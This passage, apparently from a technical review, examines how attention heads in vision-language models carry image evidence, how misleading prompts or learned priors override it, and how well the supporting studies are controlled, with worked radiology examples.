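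Gemma-4 was an exception to the finding that sinks carry nothing useful. In most of its layers, question tokens can attend only to nearby tokens and can't reach the text sink, so a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These tokens have values of ordinary size, and the model uses the information they carry. Zhang and colleagues did not test Gemma 3, but it also limits attention in most layers, so it may be more likely to form sinks of this kind with a long CT scan than with a single radiograph.

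The scoring formula avoids part of the problem with attention sinks because it ignores attention outside the target region. A ranking by total attention to the image would rank heads that attend to sinks too highly. Asking about different regions also helps. *SAGE* (2026) found that early and late layers tend to attend to the same parts of an image whatever the prompt, while the middle layers' attention changes with the prompt.

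### Localization heads and gaze heads

*Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) introduced localization heads, a few heads that consistently attend to the object named in the text. The method first keeps heads that send a lot of attention to the image, then gives priority to those with low spatial entropy, meaning their attention falls in a compact area. The attention maps of three such heads are enough to draw a box around the object without any training. A head that always attends to the same attention sink would also have low entropy, so it might pass both steps. An accurate box shows that the heads attend to the object, but not that the model needs them to answer.

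Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads whose attention moves when the question does. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. With $A_{k,k}$ for the attention that the last prompt token sends to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, a head's gaze score is

$$\text{GazeScore}(\ell,h)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k}^{(\ell,h)}$$

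A head that always attends to panel 1 can score at most 1/6, because that panel is the right one for only one question. The researchers averaged each head's scores over 500 strips and kept the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads, most of them in layers 20–28.

The researchers tested these gaze heads by steering them. They added a very large number to each head's attention scores for one panel and subtracted it for the others, so that all of the head's attention to the image went to the chosen panel. Then they asked the vision-language model what the main action in the strip was. A language model judged each answer by matching it to one of the six panels or rejecting it as junk. The answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 attempts, compared with 14.6% when they steered 100 random heads. Steering every head produced junk.

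Steering the top 100 localization heads also worked, but less well than steering gaze heads, succeeding in 60.2% of attempts. Only 26 of those 100 heads were also gaze heads. Steering gaze heads worked poorly in some models, succeeding in 39.0% of attempts in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 8.3% in Bunny-3B.

The comparison with random heads is weaker than it looks. Gandikota and Bau drew the random set from layers 20–35, and when they drew it instead from the lower-scoring half of all heads, its success rate rose from 14.6% to 38.6%. They also counted an answer as a miss if it was nearly identical to the unsteered answer, even if it described the chosen panel. This lowers the score of any set that has little effect. The question also didn't specify a panel, so the steering settled a choice that the prompt left open. The experiment shows what the heads can do when steered, but the model might not rely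 on them for an ordinary question.

### Visual retrieval heads

Park and colleagues tested whether models need such heads by disabling them. They used RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs paired with phrases that each describe one object. The model must write the coordinates of a box around that object. They scored each head by the attention from the answer tokens to the correct box, and called the highest-scoring ones visual retrieval heads. Then they set the output of the top 20 to zero.

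Accuracy fell by between 56 and 85 percentage points across eleven models (the abstract gives the largest drop as 80). Removing 20 random heads lowered it by at most 8 points. In the four models the team studied most closely, 20 heads are 1.7–2.6% of the total. The table shows these four models' accuracy on RefCOCO and the effect of changing one choice in the scoring formula.

| Model | Intact | 20 random heads removed | 20 retrieval heads removed | Scored from question tokens instead | Scored by most-attended token instead |
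|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1% | 86.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 20.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 8.8% | 15.8% | 7.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 88.9% | 32.0% | 45.7% | 64.0% |

Park and colleagues' conclusion that attention is best read from the answer tokens, and that the other choices matter little, is a fair summary for three of the models. In InternVL3.5-8B, however, replacing the sum with the most-attended token weakened the result more than reading attention from the question did.

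These heads also matter for tasks other than drawing boxes. Removing the same 20 heads from Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its accuracy on a counting benchmark from 88.4% to 74.5%, and on questions about single objects in synthetic scenes from 78.2% to 36.9%. The heads seem to come from the language model. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B have different vision encoders but related language models, and removing the heads in LLaVA-NeXT at the positions identified in Magma cut LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%.

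The test has two limitations. Setting a head's output to zero also removes anything the head reads from the text, so the damage may not come entirely from losing the image. The random heads could also come from any layer, while all 20 retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B lie in layers 17–23 of 36. A random set of 20 would have only about four heads in those layers, so layer position may account for part of the difference.

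### Twelve ways to choose 100 heads

One of these studies steered its heads and the other masked them, on different tasks, so their results are hard to compare. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied both tests to the same sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. They found the sets by varying three things:

- The question was either ordinal ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or referring ("Find the truck.").
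- They read attention from the last prompt token, the question tokens or the answer tokens.
- The images were strips of six comic panels or strips of six photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

Each of the 12 combinations gave a set of 100 heads. The gaze-head method combines an ordinal question with a reading from the last token, and the visual-retrieval method combines a referring question with a reading from the answer tokens.

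Two sets of 100 heads would share about nine by chance. Sets selected using two random halves of the same images shared 96–99 heads. Switching from comics to photographs left a median of 84 heads in common, though neither kind of image resembles a radiograph. Changing the question type left 55 in common, and changing which tokens' attention was read left 49.

The last token differs from the others more than these medians show. With referring questions, the sets from question tokens and answer tokens had 70–79 heads in common, while sets from the last token shared only 36–51 with either. Changing the question type kept only 35–37 heads the same for the last token, compared with 73–79 for the question tokens. Anyone who claims to have found "the" visual heads of a model therefore needs to state which tokens and question type they used.

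### Measuring steerability and necessity

For steerability, Kadir and Sonntag showed the model four photographs in a two-by-two grid, with a multiple-choice question whose four options matched the four photographs. They read the probabilities of the letters A to D directly, which avoids the need for a language model to judge the answers. If $c$ is the option being tested, $\rho(c)$ its photograph and $\rho(d)$ one of the other photographs, the steering score of a set $S$ is

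$$\text{CERS}(S)=\text{mean}\Big[P\big(c\mid S\to\rho(c)\big)-P\big(c\mid S\to\rho(d)\big)\Big]$$

where the arrow means that the researcher forces the heads' image attention onto that photograph. Imagine four chest films, one of which shows an effusion. Steering the heads towards that film gives "effusion" a probability of 0.70, and steering them towards another film gives it 0.45, so the score is 0.25. Taking the difference cancels any general preference for "effusion" and any side effect that doesn't depend on where the heads attend. But if 100 random heads give 0.68 and 0.42, their score is 0.26, and there is nothing special about the chosen set as a lever.

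For necessity, the researchers blocked the set's attention to the image and left its attention to the text alone. They asked a four-option question about a photograph that showed the correct answer (matched) and repeated it with a photograph that showed none of the options (mismatched). With $P^S$ for the probability of the correct letter after blocking,

$$\text{NCS}(S)=\big(P_{\text{matched}}-P^{S}_{\text{matched}}\big)-\big(P_{\text{mismatched}}-P^{S}_{\text{mismatched}}\big)$$

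In one run, blocking the heads found using referring questions, question tokens and COCO photographs lowered the matched probability from 0.995 to 0.883 and raised the mismatched probability from 0.217 to 0.230. The score is (0.995 − 0.883) − (0.217 − 0.230) = 0.125.

A second necessity test, which also used a grid, compared hiding the correct photograph from the heads with hiding one of the others. Both versions hide the same amount of area, so general damage cancels out. The highest possible score on this test was 0.716.

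Every set also had layer-matched random controls. If a set had 12 heads in layer 20 and five in layer 21, each control had 12 other heads from layer 20 and five others from layer 21. The table lists results for comics first and COCO second.

| Question and tokens read | Necessity, single photo | Necessity, grid | Steering | Steering, mean of random controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, last token | −0.009 / −0.002 | 0.004 / 0.001 | −0.003 / 0.159 | −0.039 / 0.092 |
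| Ordinal, question | 0.043 / 0.036 | 0.194 / 0.222 | 0.139 / 0.169 | 0.061 / −0.056 |
| Ordinal, answer | 0.017 / 0.038 | 0.226 / 0.268 | 0.033 / 0.073 | −0.079 / 0.025 |
| Referring, last token | 0.002 / −0.002 | 0.005 / 0.007 | −0.303 / −0.132 | 0.303 / 0.257 |
| Referring, question | 0.116 / 0.126 | 0.381 / 0.333 | 0.173 / 0.148 | −0.086 / 0.147 |
| Referring, answer | 0.030 / 0.010 | 0.247 / 0.181 | 0.078 / 0.102 | 0.173 / 0.084 |

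None of the 12 sets steered significantly better than its random controls. Some sets beat the average of their controls by a wide margin, but individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84. With that much variation, comparing against only one random set could make almost any set look good or bad.

This means that the single random set in the gaze-head study is not enough to show that gaze heads are special. It doesn't refute the study's 83.1% result, because Kadir and Sonntag didn't repeat the comic-strip test with many random sets. The strength of the steering may also matter. In a small pilot with much weaker steering, the two sets of heads from referring questions and question tokens scored 0.869 and 0.789, above all five of their random controls. Five controls are too few to be sure, but forcing all of a head's image attention onto one region may be such a large change that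 the choice of heads stops mattering.

The necessity results were much clearer. The same two sets scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the mean of 250 random controls. Those figures are large partly because the random sets hardly varied (standard deviation 0.007). The effect was moderate, since the model still gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.88 when none of the 100 heads could read the photograph. On the grid, where the heads had to select the right photograph from four, blocking them removed about half of the possible effect.

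High attention to the image did not explain why these heads were necessary. The 100 heads with the most attention to image tokens scored −0.002.

### Question tokens or answer tokens

Park and colleagues found the most important heads by reading from the answer tokens, but in Kadir and Sonntag's tests, the strongest sets of heads came from the question tokens. Both studies used Qwen3-VL-8B, so a difference between models can't explain the conflicting results.

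Differences between the tasks probably explain much of it. To draw a box, a model writes several coordinates one at a time and can attend to the image again for each. The multiple-choice test uses only the probability of the first letter, which the model computes at the last prompt token, before it writes anything. A head that attends to the image only while the model is writing could therefore be essential for drawing boxes but have no effect on this test.

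The multiple-choice format may also favour the question tokens. Kadir and Sonntag's strongest COCO set had a necessity score of 0.140 when they blocked it only at the tokens between the image and the last token, which include the question and the options, and 0.000 when they blocked it only at the last token. This fits the route through the options that Testa and colleagues found. In Kim and colleagues' study, where the prompts had no options, the last few prompt tokens mattered most. Last-token heads might therefore be necessary for a plain question such as "Is there a pleural effusion?"

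The comparison also depends on how many heads are removed. When Park and colleagues removed 50 heads instead of 20, removing those chosen from question tokens reduced accuracy more than removing those chosen from answer tokens in two of their four models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, accuracy fell to 7.2% without the question-token heads and to 9.3% without the answer-token heads. Kadir and Sonntag mostly worked with 100 heads, and at that number the two methods select largely the same ones.

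The disagreement is therefore mainly about which heads rank highest. On the grid test, every set of heads selected from answer tokens was also necessary, and on ordinal questions these sets scored slightly higher than those selected from question tokens. In all five other models tested, the answer-token set scored higher than its random control, and it had the highest necessity score in InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3.5-9B.

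One study also deleted the heads' whole output, while the other removed only their attention to the image. Nobody has yet masked both kinds of heads in the same way on both tasks, which would show how much of the difference in their results comes from the task alone.

### Controls for a claim about heads

Suppose someone claims that, in the invented case, 20 heads carry the evidence from the left lung base to the answer. Kadir and Sonntag recommend several checks that apply here, and the disagreement between the studies suggests the last one in this list.

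1. Compare the heads with many layer-matched random sets, and report where they fall among them. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high, then $p=(b+1)/(R+1)$. With 20 random sets, $p$ can't go below 1/21, or 0.048. That is not low enough when a researcher tests 12 sets at once, which is why two of the sets had 250 controls. The random sets should also attend to the image about as much as the chosen heads do.
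2. Try to produce the same result with damage alone. The mismatched photograph can't rule this out, because the model is already guessing there and has little accuracy to lose. Kadir and Sonntag therefore blocked image attention in heads that attend to sinks, in heads that attend mostly to text, in three whole layers, and in up to 400 random heads. None of these sets scored above 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the chosen heads.
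3. Check that the test questions need the image. Across eight benchmarks converted for these tests, the model should have been right about 25% of the time with a mismatched image. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, it was right 73% of the time. Near-duplicate options and lopsided answers caused some of these problems.
4. Repeat the test with more and fewer heads. In the COCO set above, the top 20 heads scored only 0.015 for necessity, and the interval around that score included zero.
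5. Use the task and wording that the model will meet in practice, on films that played no part in choosing the heads. If the hospital's software asks for a written report, the test should mask the heads while the model writes one, and count how often the effusion disappears from the text.

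## When text or prior knowledge overrides the image

A model's attention heads can correctly carry the evidence from the left lung base, and its answer can still contradict the film. The prompt may contain a false statement, such as a "known left effusion" that has since cleared. The model may rely on something it learned in training, such as that the heart is on the left. Or the film may show too little to decide, and the model answers anyway. These errors can look alike in the model's answers, but a tester can separate them with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect.

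| Cause | First input | Second input | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text | Healthy film: "Is there an effusion?" | Same film and question, plus "Known left effusion" | "No" becomes "Yes" |
| Learned expectation | Ordinary film: "Which side is the heart on?" | Film of a patient whose heart is on the right, same question | The answer stays "Left" |
| Too little evidence | Film with an effusion, with "unknown" as a permitted answer | Same film with both lung bases covered | The answer stays "Yes" |

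Each pair is informative only if the model answers correctly on the first input. The heart example also needs a probe to check whether the model encoded the heart's position, because if it didn't, the failure is perceptual. In the blue-banana study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, models encoded the visible colour even when they answered with the usual one. Unlike the tests in *Mirage*, the last pair gives the model an image.

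Testing the effect of misleading text requires care because adding any sentence changes the prompt. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found that text dominated the decisions of the models they tested. Irrelevant clinical history also swayed the answers, and small changes in wording could reverse a correct reading of the image. Testers should therefore also try an irrelevant sentence about as long as the misleading one, and several wordings of the question.

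The strength of the visual evidence matters too. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that misstated the number of objects in an image, such as a request to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but increasingly went along with the prompt as the number of objects grew, perhaps because their own counts became less reliable. Removing a small set of attention heads reduced these errors by at least 40% in the three models studied.

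### What colour is a strawberry usually?

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied learned expectations by keeping the image the same and changing the question. They used 467 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The correct answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is "blue", while the correct answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is "red".

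The five models were right 86–96% of the time when the question asked about the image or when the image agreed with the expected answer. Accuracy fell to between 17.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) and 55.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) when the question asked for the usual colour but the picture showed another. The typical error was therefore to report the colour in the image instead of the usual one, which is the reverse of a grounding failure. The experiment is still useful here because it shows which components a model needs to answer from what it learned in training.

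To find those components, the researchers kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 per model. They copied each head's output at the last position from one run into the other, in both directions, and measured how far the answer moved. They combined the two results into one score and selected heads whose score was more than two standard deviations from the average. Copying the output of a "promoting" head moved the answer towards the run the output came from, and copying that of a "suppressing" head moved it away.

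The table shows how often the answer switched to the competing colour when the researchers set the outputs of all the promoting heads to zero.

| Model | Promoting heads | "Usually" answers that switched | "Here" answers that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
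| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it with prior knowledge. The gap between the last two columns is large in every model, which supports the claim that overriding the image depends on a small set of heads. The claim that models follow the image by default is less secure, because in at least some models reporting the visible colour also depends on particular heads. When the researchers changed the image instead of the question, they found other sets of heads, some overlapping with the first. Removing these switched 40.6% of the "here" answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 32.1% in LLaVA-NeXT, but only 1.8% in PaliGemma 10B.

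According to the abstract, 2.5–4.8% of heads are causally necessary, but that figure includes the suppressing heads, whose removal had much less effect. The promoting heads alone make up 1.6–3.8%. The share is small partly because of the selection rule, since about 4.6% of any bell-shaped distribution lies more than two standard deviations from its average. The removal results are better evidence that few heads matter, but the paper compares removing the promoting heads only with removing the suppressing ones, which are fewer in every model, and not with removing random heads from the same layers.

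The two questions also differ in wording, so some of these heads may respond to the word "usually" rather than resolve a conflict between image and memory. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest asking both questions about both versions of each image. They also excluded every case in which a model said "red" when asked about the blue strawberry in the image. Removing the promoting heads in those cases and counting how many answers became "blue" would directly test whether the heads cause grounding failures.

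A smaller test suggests that the heads are not specific to colour. It used 42 odd scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, but only 17 to 33 were usable for each model. Repeating the selection on these scenes recovered 83–100% of the original promoting heads. Removing the newly selected heads switched 38.1–59.3% of answers about what is usual and 3.7–14.3% of answers about the image. The difference between these two rates was statistically significant in four of the five models.

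### Heads that route and heads that write

The promoting heads seem to be of two kinds. For each head, the researchers subtracted its output under one question from its output under the other and applied the logit lens to the difference. For a few late heads, the visible colour was among the 20 highest-scoring words in more than 80% of examples. The researchers call these writing heads because they add the answer itself to the residual stream. Most of the other promoting heads almost never produced the colour word, although removing them affected the answer. The researchers call these routing heads because they think the heads control what information reaches later components.

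In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads sent more attention to the image when the question said "here", by an average of 0.19 to 0.24 of a head's total attention. In PaliGemma, the selected heads sent between 0.5 and 0.9 of their attention to the image, and this share barely changed between the two questions. Yet removing PaliGemma's promoting heads switched most of the "usually" answers.

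As in the four-patch example, the values a head reads can change while its attention stays the same. The value at the strawberry might represent "blue" in one run and "red" in the other. PaliGemma lets image tokens attend to the question, so its wording could change the image tokens before the head reads them. The study doesn't test that explanation. It also sums attention over the whole image, so it would miss a head that shifted its attention between parts of the image.

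The models also differ in how much they rely on any one head. In PaliGemma 3B, removing a single head in layer 15 switched 58.7% of the "usually" answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing any single head switched no more than 9.4%. Of the answers that changed when all 21 promoting heads were removed together, 85.5% did not change when any one of those heads was removed alone.

### Objects that are not in the photograph

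Prior knowledge can also lead a model to report things that aren't there. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested five models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether a photograph contains an object. In the version they used, the absent objects often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a fork when the photograph shows a plate.

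The researchers added strong noise to the image tokens, then restored one attention or feed-forward step at a time and measured how far the margin moved towards the correct answer. They compared each step's effect on questions the model had answered correctly with its effect on questions where it had reported an absent object. They assigned steps with a larger effect on correct answers to a "visual grounding pathway" and steps with a larger effect on the errors to a "hallucination pathway". Between 26 and 48 steps per model met their thresholds. The hallucination steps were mostly in early layers and at the two ends of the network, and the grounding steps were mostly in middle and late layers.

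Restoring the grounding steps usually favoured the correct answer when the model had been right, and the wrong answer when it had been wrong. Liu and colleagues call this a polarity flip and infer that language priors had taken over the model's visual representations.

A simpler explanation is that restoring any step that carries information from the original run tends to move the margin for the correct answer toward its value in that run. Suppose the margin is 0 with the noisy image, and with the original image it is +3 on a question the model gets right and −2 on one it gets wrong. Restoring such a step will tend to raise the margin on the first question and lower it on the second. The same would happen if the vision encoder had mistaken a spoon for a fork, which has nothing to do with expectations. The rule for choosing grounding steps also required a larger effect on correct answers,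 so some drop on the errors was built in.

The suppression experiment is a more direct test. The researchers multiplied the outputs of the hallucination steps by 0.25 or 0.5, using only the ten strongest steps in LLaVA. They report that this cut false reports of objects by 40–76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. However, the models also missed more objects, which those figures don't show. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported accuracies and false-report rates, assuming that half of the questions are about objects that are present, as in the set used to choose the settings.

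| Model | False reports, before | After | Missed objects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% | 3.0% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% | 4.4% | 12.0% | 26.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% | 5.6% | 7.6% | 21.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 15.4% |

Llama's accuracy barely changed (84.8% to 84.6%) because a rise in missed objects roughly offset the drop in invented ones. Much of the apparent improvement is therefore a shift towards answering "No". A radiology model with the same shift would invent fewer effusions but miss more real ones.

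The random control doesn't rule this out. On three of the models, the researchers scaled the same number of randomly chosen steps, with five draws each, and false reports rose by 0.7 to 7.2 points on average. The choice of steps clearly matters, but a set that makes a model say "No" more often would pass this test. The same problem affects a second benchmark, AMBER, because the correct answer to every AMBER question in the experiment was "No". False reports about relations between objects fell by 36–47% in three models on that benchmark.

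### False sentences and covered evidence in medical images

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, study misleading text and missing evidence in the same medical models. They call it "arbitration failure" when false text overrides a correct reading of the image, and "brake failure" when the model gives a definite answer although the image shows too little to support one. Their method, also called CRAFT, looks for the attention heads behind each failure and removes them.

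The arbitration test took yes/no questions that a model answered correctly from the image and added a sentence stating the wrong answer. The brake failure test covered the relevant part of the image with an enlarged black patch and allowed the model to answer "unknown".

To find the layers involved in arbitration, they measured a margin $\delta$, the log probability of the wrong answer minus that of the correct one. A positive margin means that the model prefers the wrong answer. They ran the model without the false sentence, ran it again with the sentence, and copied activations near the answer from the first run into the second, one layer $l$ at a time. The conflict score of a layer is

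$$S(l)=\left|\delta_{\text{conflict}}-\delta_{\text{base}}\right|-\left|\delta_{\text{patched}}(l)-\delta_{\text{base}}\right|$$

Suppose the margin is −2 without the sentence, +1 with it and −1 after patching. The score is |1 − (−2)| − |−1 − (−2)| = 3 − 1 = 2. The sentence moved the margin by 3 and the patch undid 2 of that, so the normalised recovery defined earlier would be 2/3. An overshoot counts the same as a shortfall of the same size, so the score would also be 2 if patching moved the margin to −3.

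The researchers removed one head at a time from the high-scoring layers. They selected a head if removing it weakened the effect of the false sentence but hardly affected accuracy on ordinary inputs. For brake failure, they looked for layers where weakening every head made "unknown" more likely on a covered image, then tested the heads in those layers. The name "brake heads" is confusing because removing these heads makes the model abstain more often.

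Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, and InternVL3.5 4B each have 36 layers. The arbitration heads were in layers 12–22 of Hulu-Med and roughly 13–22 of InternVL3.5. The brake signal was strongest later, in layers 31–35 of Hulu-Med and 25–35 of InternVL3.5. Hulu-Med's layers 32–35 also had high conflict scores, but no single head there had much effect on whether the model followed the false sentence. As with the dot-counting curves, high scores are expected so close to the output.

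The paper also reports that the two sets of heads did not overlap. On the SLAKE benchmark, Hulu-Med had ten arbitration heads and six brake heads out of 1,152. Two random sets of those sizes would share only 0.05 heads on average, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, and the difference in layers is stronger evidence.

### What removing the heads changed

The position of the false sentence strongly affected how often the models followed it. The table shows the rates for two models on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions.

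| Position of the sentence | Hulu-Med 4B, intact | Random heads removed | Arbitration heads removed | InternVL3.5 4B, intact | Random heads removed | Arbitration heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the prompt | 33.33% | 33.59% | 15.38% | 30.29% | 34.29% | 9.14% |
| Before the question | 44.62% | 40.77% | 14.36% | 21.71% | 24.00% | 7.43% |
| Before the answer | 98.21% | 98.72% | 70.26% | 60.57% | 77.71% | 19.43% |

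When the sentence came before the question, Hulu-Med followed it about two thirds less often after six attention heads were removed. When the sentence came just before the answer, the model still followed it 70.26% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that text in that position affects the answer through a shorter route that bypasses many of the selected heads.

Moving the sentence to the start of the prompt, without changing the model, reduced Hulu-Med's rate from 98.21% to 33.33%, a larger drop than from removing the heads. A hospital could therefore try putting clinical history at the start of the prompt before editing a model's internals. It would need to check that the model still uses that history when it is accurate.

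In an analysis of Hulu-Med on VQA-RAD, removing the arbitration heads raised accuracy from 63.4% to 88.4% when the correct answer was "yes" and from 46.8% to 94.4% when it was "no", so the improvement doesn't come from a general preference for one answer. These gains are better evidence of a real correction than the POPE results, where fewer false reports came with more missed objects.

On SLAKE images with the relevant region covered, removing Hulu-Med's brake heads raised the rate of "unknown" answers from 37.88% to 65.15%, compared with 45.45% after removing random heads. For InternVL3.5, removing the brake heads raised the rate from 22.58% to 32.26%, while removing random heads lowered it to 16.13%.

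A model can sometimes reasonably give an answer other than "unknown" when the image is covered. For example, one SLAKE question is whether the liver or the kidney is bigger. The model could answer "liver" from general knowledge, although that would not show that it had used the image. It instead answered "kidney", both before and after the heads were removed.

The researchers also trained probes on Hulu-Med. By layers 17–21, one probe detected almost perfectly whether the prompt contained the false sentence. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would follow the sentence, was most accurate three to five layers later. Removing the arbitration heads reduced the second probe's accuracy but not the first's. The researchers interpret this as the model detecting the conflict before it commits to an answer. But the first probe may have detected the added wording rather than the conflict.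 Testing it on true sentences written in the same style would help distinguish these possibilities.

### How strong are the controls?

CRAFT's random controls removed as many heads as the chosen sets contained, but the paper doesn't describe them as layer-matched. The results are averages over three random seeds. Even if each seed used a different set of heads, three sets are too few to show that the chosen heads are unusual, because the lowest possible *p* is 1/4 by the formula given earlier. The paper reports permutation tests with *p* below 0.01, but it doesn't describe them as comparisons with many random sets of heads.

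Layer matching matters because removing random heads also changed the models' behavior. It raised InternVL3.5's rate of following the false sentence from 60.57% to 77.71% in one condition. In Hulu-Med, it raised abstention by 7.57 points, more than a quarter of the 27.27-point rise from removing the brake heads. Some of the rise from removing the brake heads could therefore come from general damage to late layers, and layer-matched controls would show how much.

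The description of the test questions is also inconsistent. The paper says that it kept only questions on which the false sentence changed a correct answer to the wrong one. The intact model should therefore have followed the sentence every time, but the reported rate was 44.62% when the sentence came before the question. The evaluation must have included other questions, and the paper doesn't explain how it chose them.

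### The cost on readable images

Removing brake heads substantially reduced accuracy on uncovered SLAKE images, according to the appendix, although the main text says that removing them restores abstention without degrading correct answers. Accuracy fell from 100% to 90.67% for Hulu-Med 4B, 88.87% for InternVL3.5 4B and 93.20% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy started at 100% because the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly.

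The paper reports two different accuracies for Hulu-Med on SLAKE after random heads are removed, 88.40% in one table and 96.90% in another. Removing the brake heads lowers accuracy less than removing random heads if the first figure is right, but more if the second is.

The paper doesn't report how many of the lost answers became "unknown" and how many became wrong diagnoses, so it doesn't directly show whether abstention rises on readable images. A test with added noise suggests that it might. After the researchers removed the brake heads, abstention rose by 33.64 points with the weakest noise and 32.05 points with the strongest. They interpret this as better abstention on degraded images. But if the heads controlled how the model responds to missing evidence, the rise should probably have depended on how much evidence was missing. A general tendency to say "unknown" more often would produce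 a nearly constant rise like this one.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 films, 50 of which are too poor to read, and the SLAKE figures for Hulu-Med apply. By a rough calculation, removing the brake heads would make the model correctly abstain on about 14 more of the poor films but lose about 89 correct answers on the other 950. That could still be worthwhile if most of those 89 answers became "unknown" and a doctor then read the films, but not if many became wrong diagnoses.

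Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the model's weaker tendency to commit to an answer. They propose a small classifier that would turn the heads off only when it detects a conflict, partly so that the model doesn't abstain too often on clear cases. In preliminary experiments the classifier added less than 0.5% to the running time, but they report no accuracy results for it.

### When the clinical history is true

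Text in a request is often correct, and a good reader should use it. Suppose a hazy film leaves a 50% probability of an effusion, and the patient's symptoms are four times as common in people with an effusion as in people without one. The symptoms raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. A model without the attention heads it uses to read the symptoms would stay at 50%.

CRAFT doesn't show whether its intervention causes this loss. The researchers wrote sentences asserting the correct answer but used them only to select questions. They report no results with true sentences after removing the arbitration heads. The models could answer the selected questions correctly from the image alone, so a true sentence had little to add. There is some reason for concern, because later layers attended less to the false sentence after the heads were removed, and the same heads may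 help the model read true statements in that position.

A better test would use hard-to-read films with a true history, a false history and no history, before and after removing the heads. If accuracy with the true history fell to the level with no history, the model would have lost useful information along with the misleading text. The proposed classifier would not solve this by itself, because detecting that the text and the image disagree doesn't show which is wrong.

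## Grounding errors in models that click, grasp or drive

Unlike a yes-or-no answer about an effusion, a click or a steering command can be wrong by any amount, and how much the error matters depends on what is nearby. A click 28 pixels too low does no harm on a large button, but in a menu it may select "Delete" instead of "Rename".

Numerical answers also complicate the patching tests. A model that writes coordinates one digit at a time gives each possible digit a score, and those scores don't reflect distance. Positions 199 and 200 begin with different digits but are one pixel apart, much closer than 100 and 199, which begin with the same digit. A patch that changes the first digit could therefore move the click by one pixel or by hundreds, so a tester should also measure how far the click moves.

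Each output changes the next image the model receives, so errors can build up. A robot that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will complete only about 36% of its tasks. Tests on recorded images miss this buildup because every recording starts before the model has made an error. Closed-loop tests, in which the model acts and receives the resulting images, can detect it.

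### Clicking one patch too low

In *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Neo, Zheng and colleagues tested UI-TARS 1.5 7B, an open model that reads screenshots and writes commands such as "click(154,154)". They gave it 1,445 images of a single coloured square on a plain grey background and prompted it to click on the square. Each image was divided into a 17 × 17 grid of patches, each 28 pixels a side, and the square filled exactly one patch. The images showed the square in every grid position in each of five colours.

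The model clicked the correct patch in 413 images (28.6%), one patch too low in 837 (57.9%) and two patches too low in 76. It missed in 71.4% of the images overall, though the abstract describes this as misclicking about half the time. A logit lens showed that the model's confidence in each digit rose sharply in the last two layers, even when the digit was wrong.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations just before the coordinates. Around layer 14, a probe recovered the square's true position with an average error below 10 pixels, close enough to hit the right patch. A probe for the position the model clicked had an error of 16–20 pixels. A third probe predicted whether the model would click one patch too low, with a balanced accuracy of 80% in late layers.

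Neo and colleagues used activation patching on one pair of images, with a blue square at (154, 154) in one and (238, 238) in the other. Copying activations between the two runs had a strong effect in layers 21–25 at the marker that opens the coordinates. They conclude that the model represents both the correct location and an incorrect one, and that its late layers select the wrong one.

There is good evidence that the model encodes the correct location, but weaker evidence that it also encodes a separate, incorrect one. A probe that decoded the true row and always added one patch would be off by only about 10 pixels vertically, leaving aside the 8% of clicks that landed elsewhere. An error of 16–20 pixels therefore doesn't require a second stored location. The probe behind the 80% result may simply have learned which positions tend to produce errors, because each position appears in five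 colours and the paper doesn't describe keeping positions separate between training and test images.

The patching result doesn't locate the error either. The experiment measured the first digit of the answer, which belongs to the horizontal coordinate, but the model's typical mistake was vertical. A more direct test would use many pairs of images with squares one row apart and measure the digits of the vertical coordinate.

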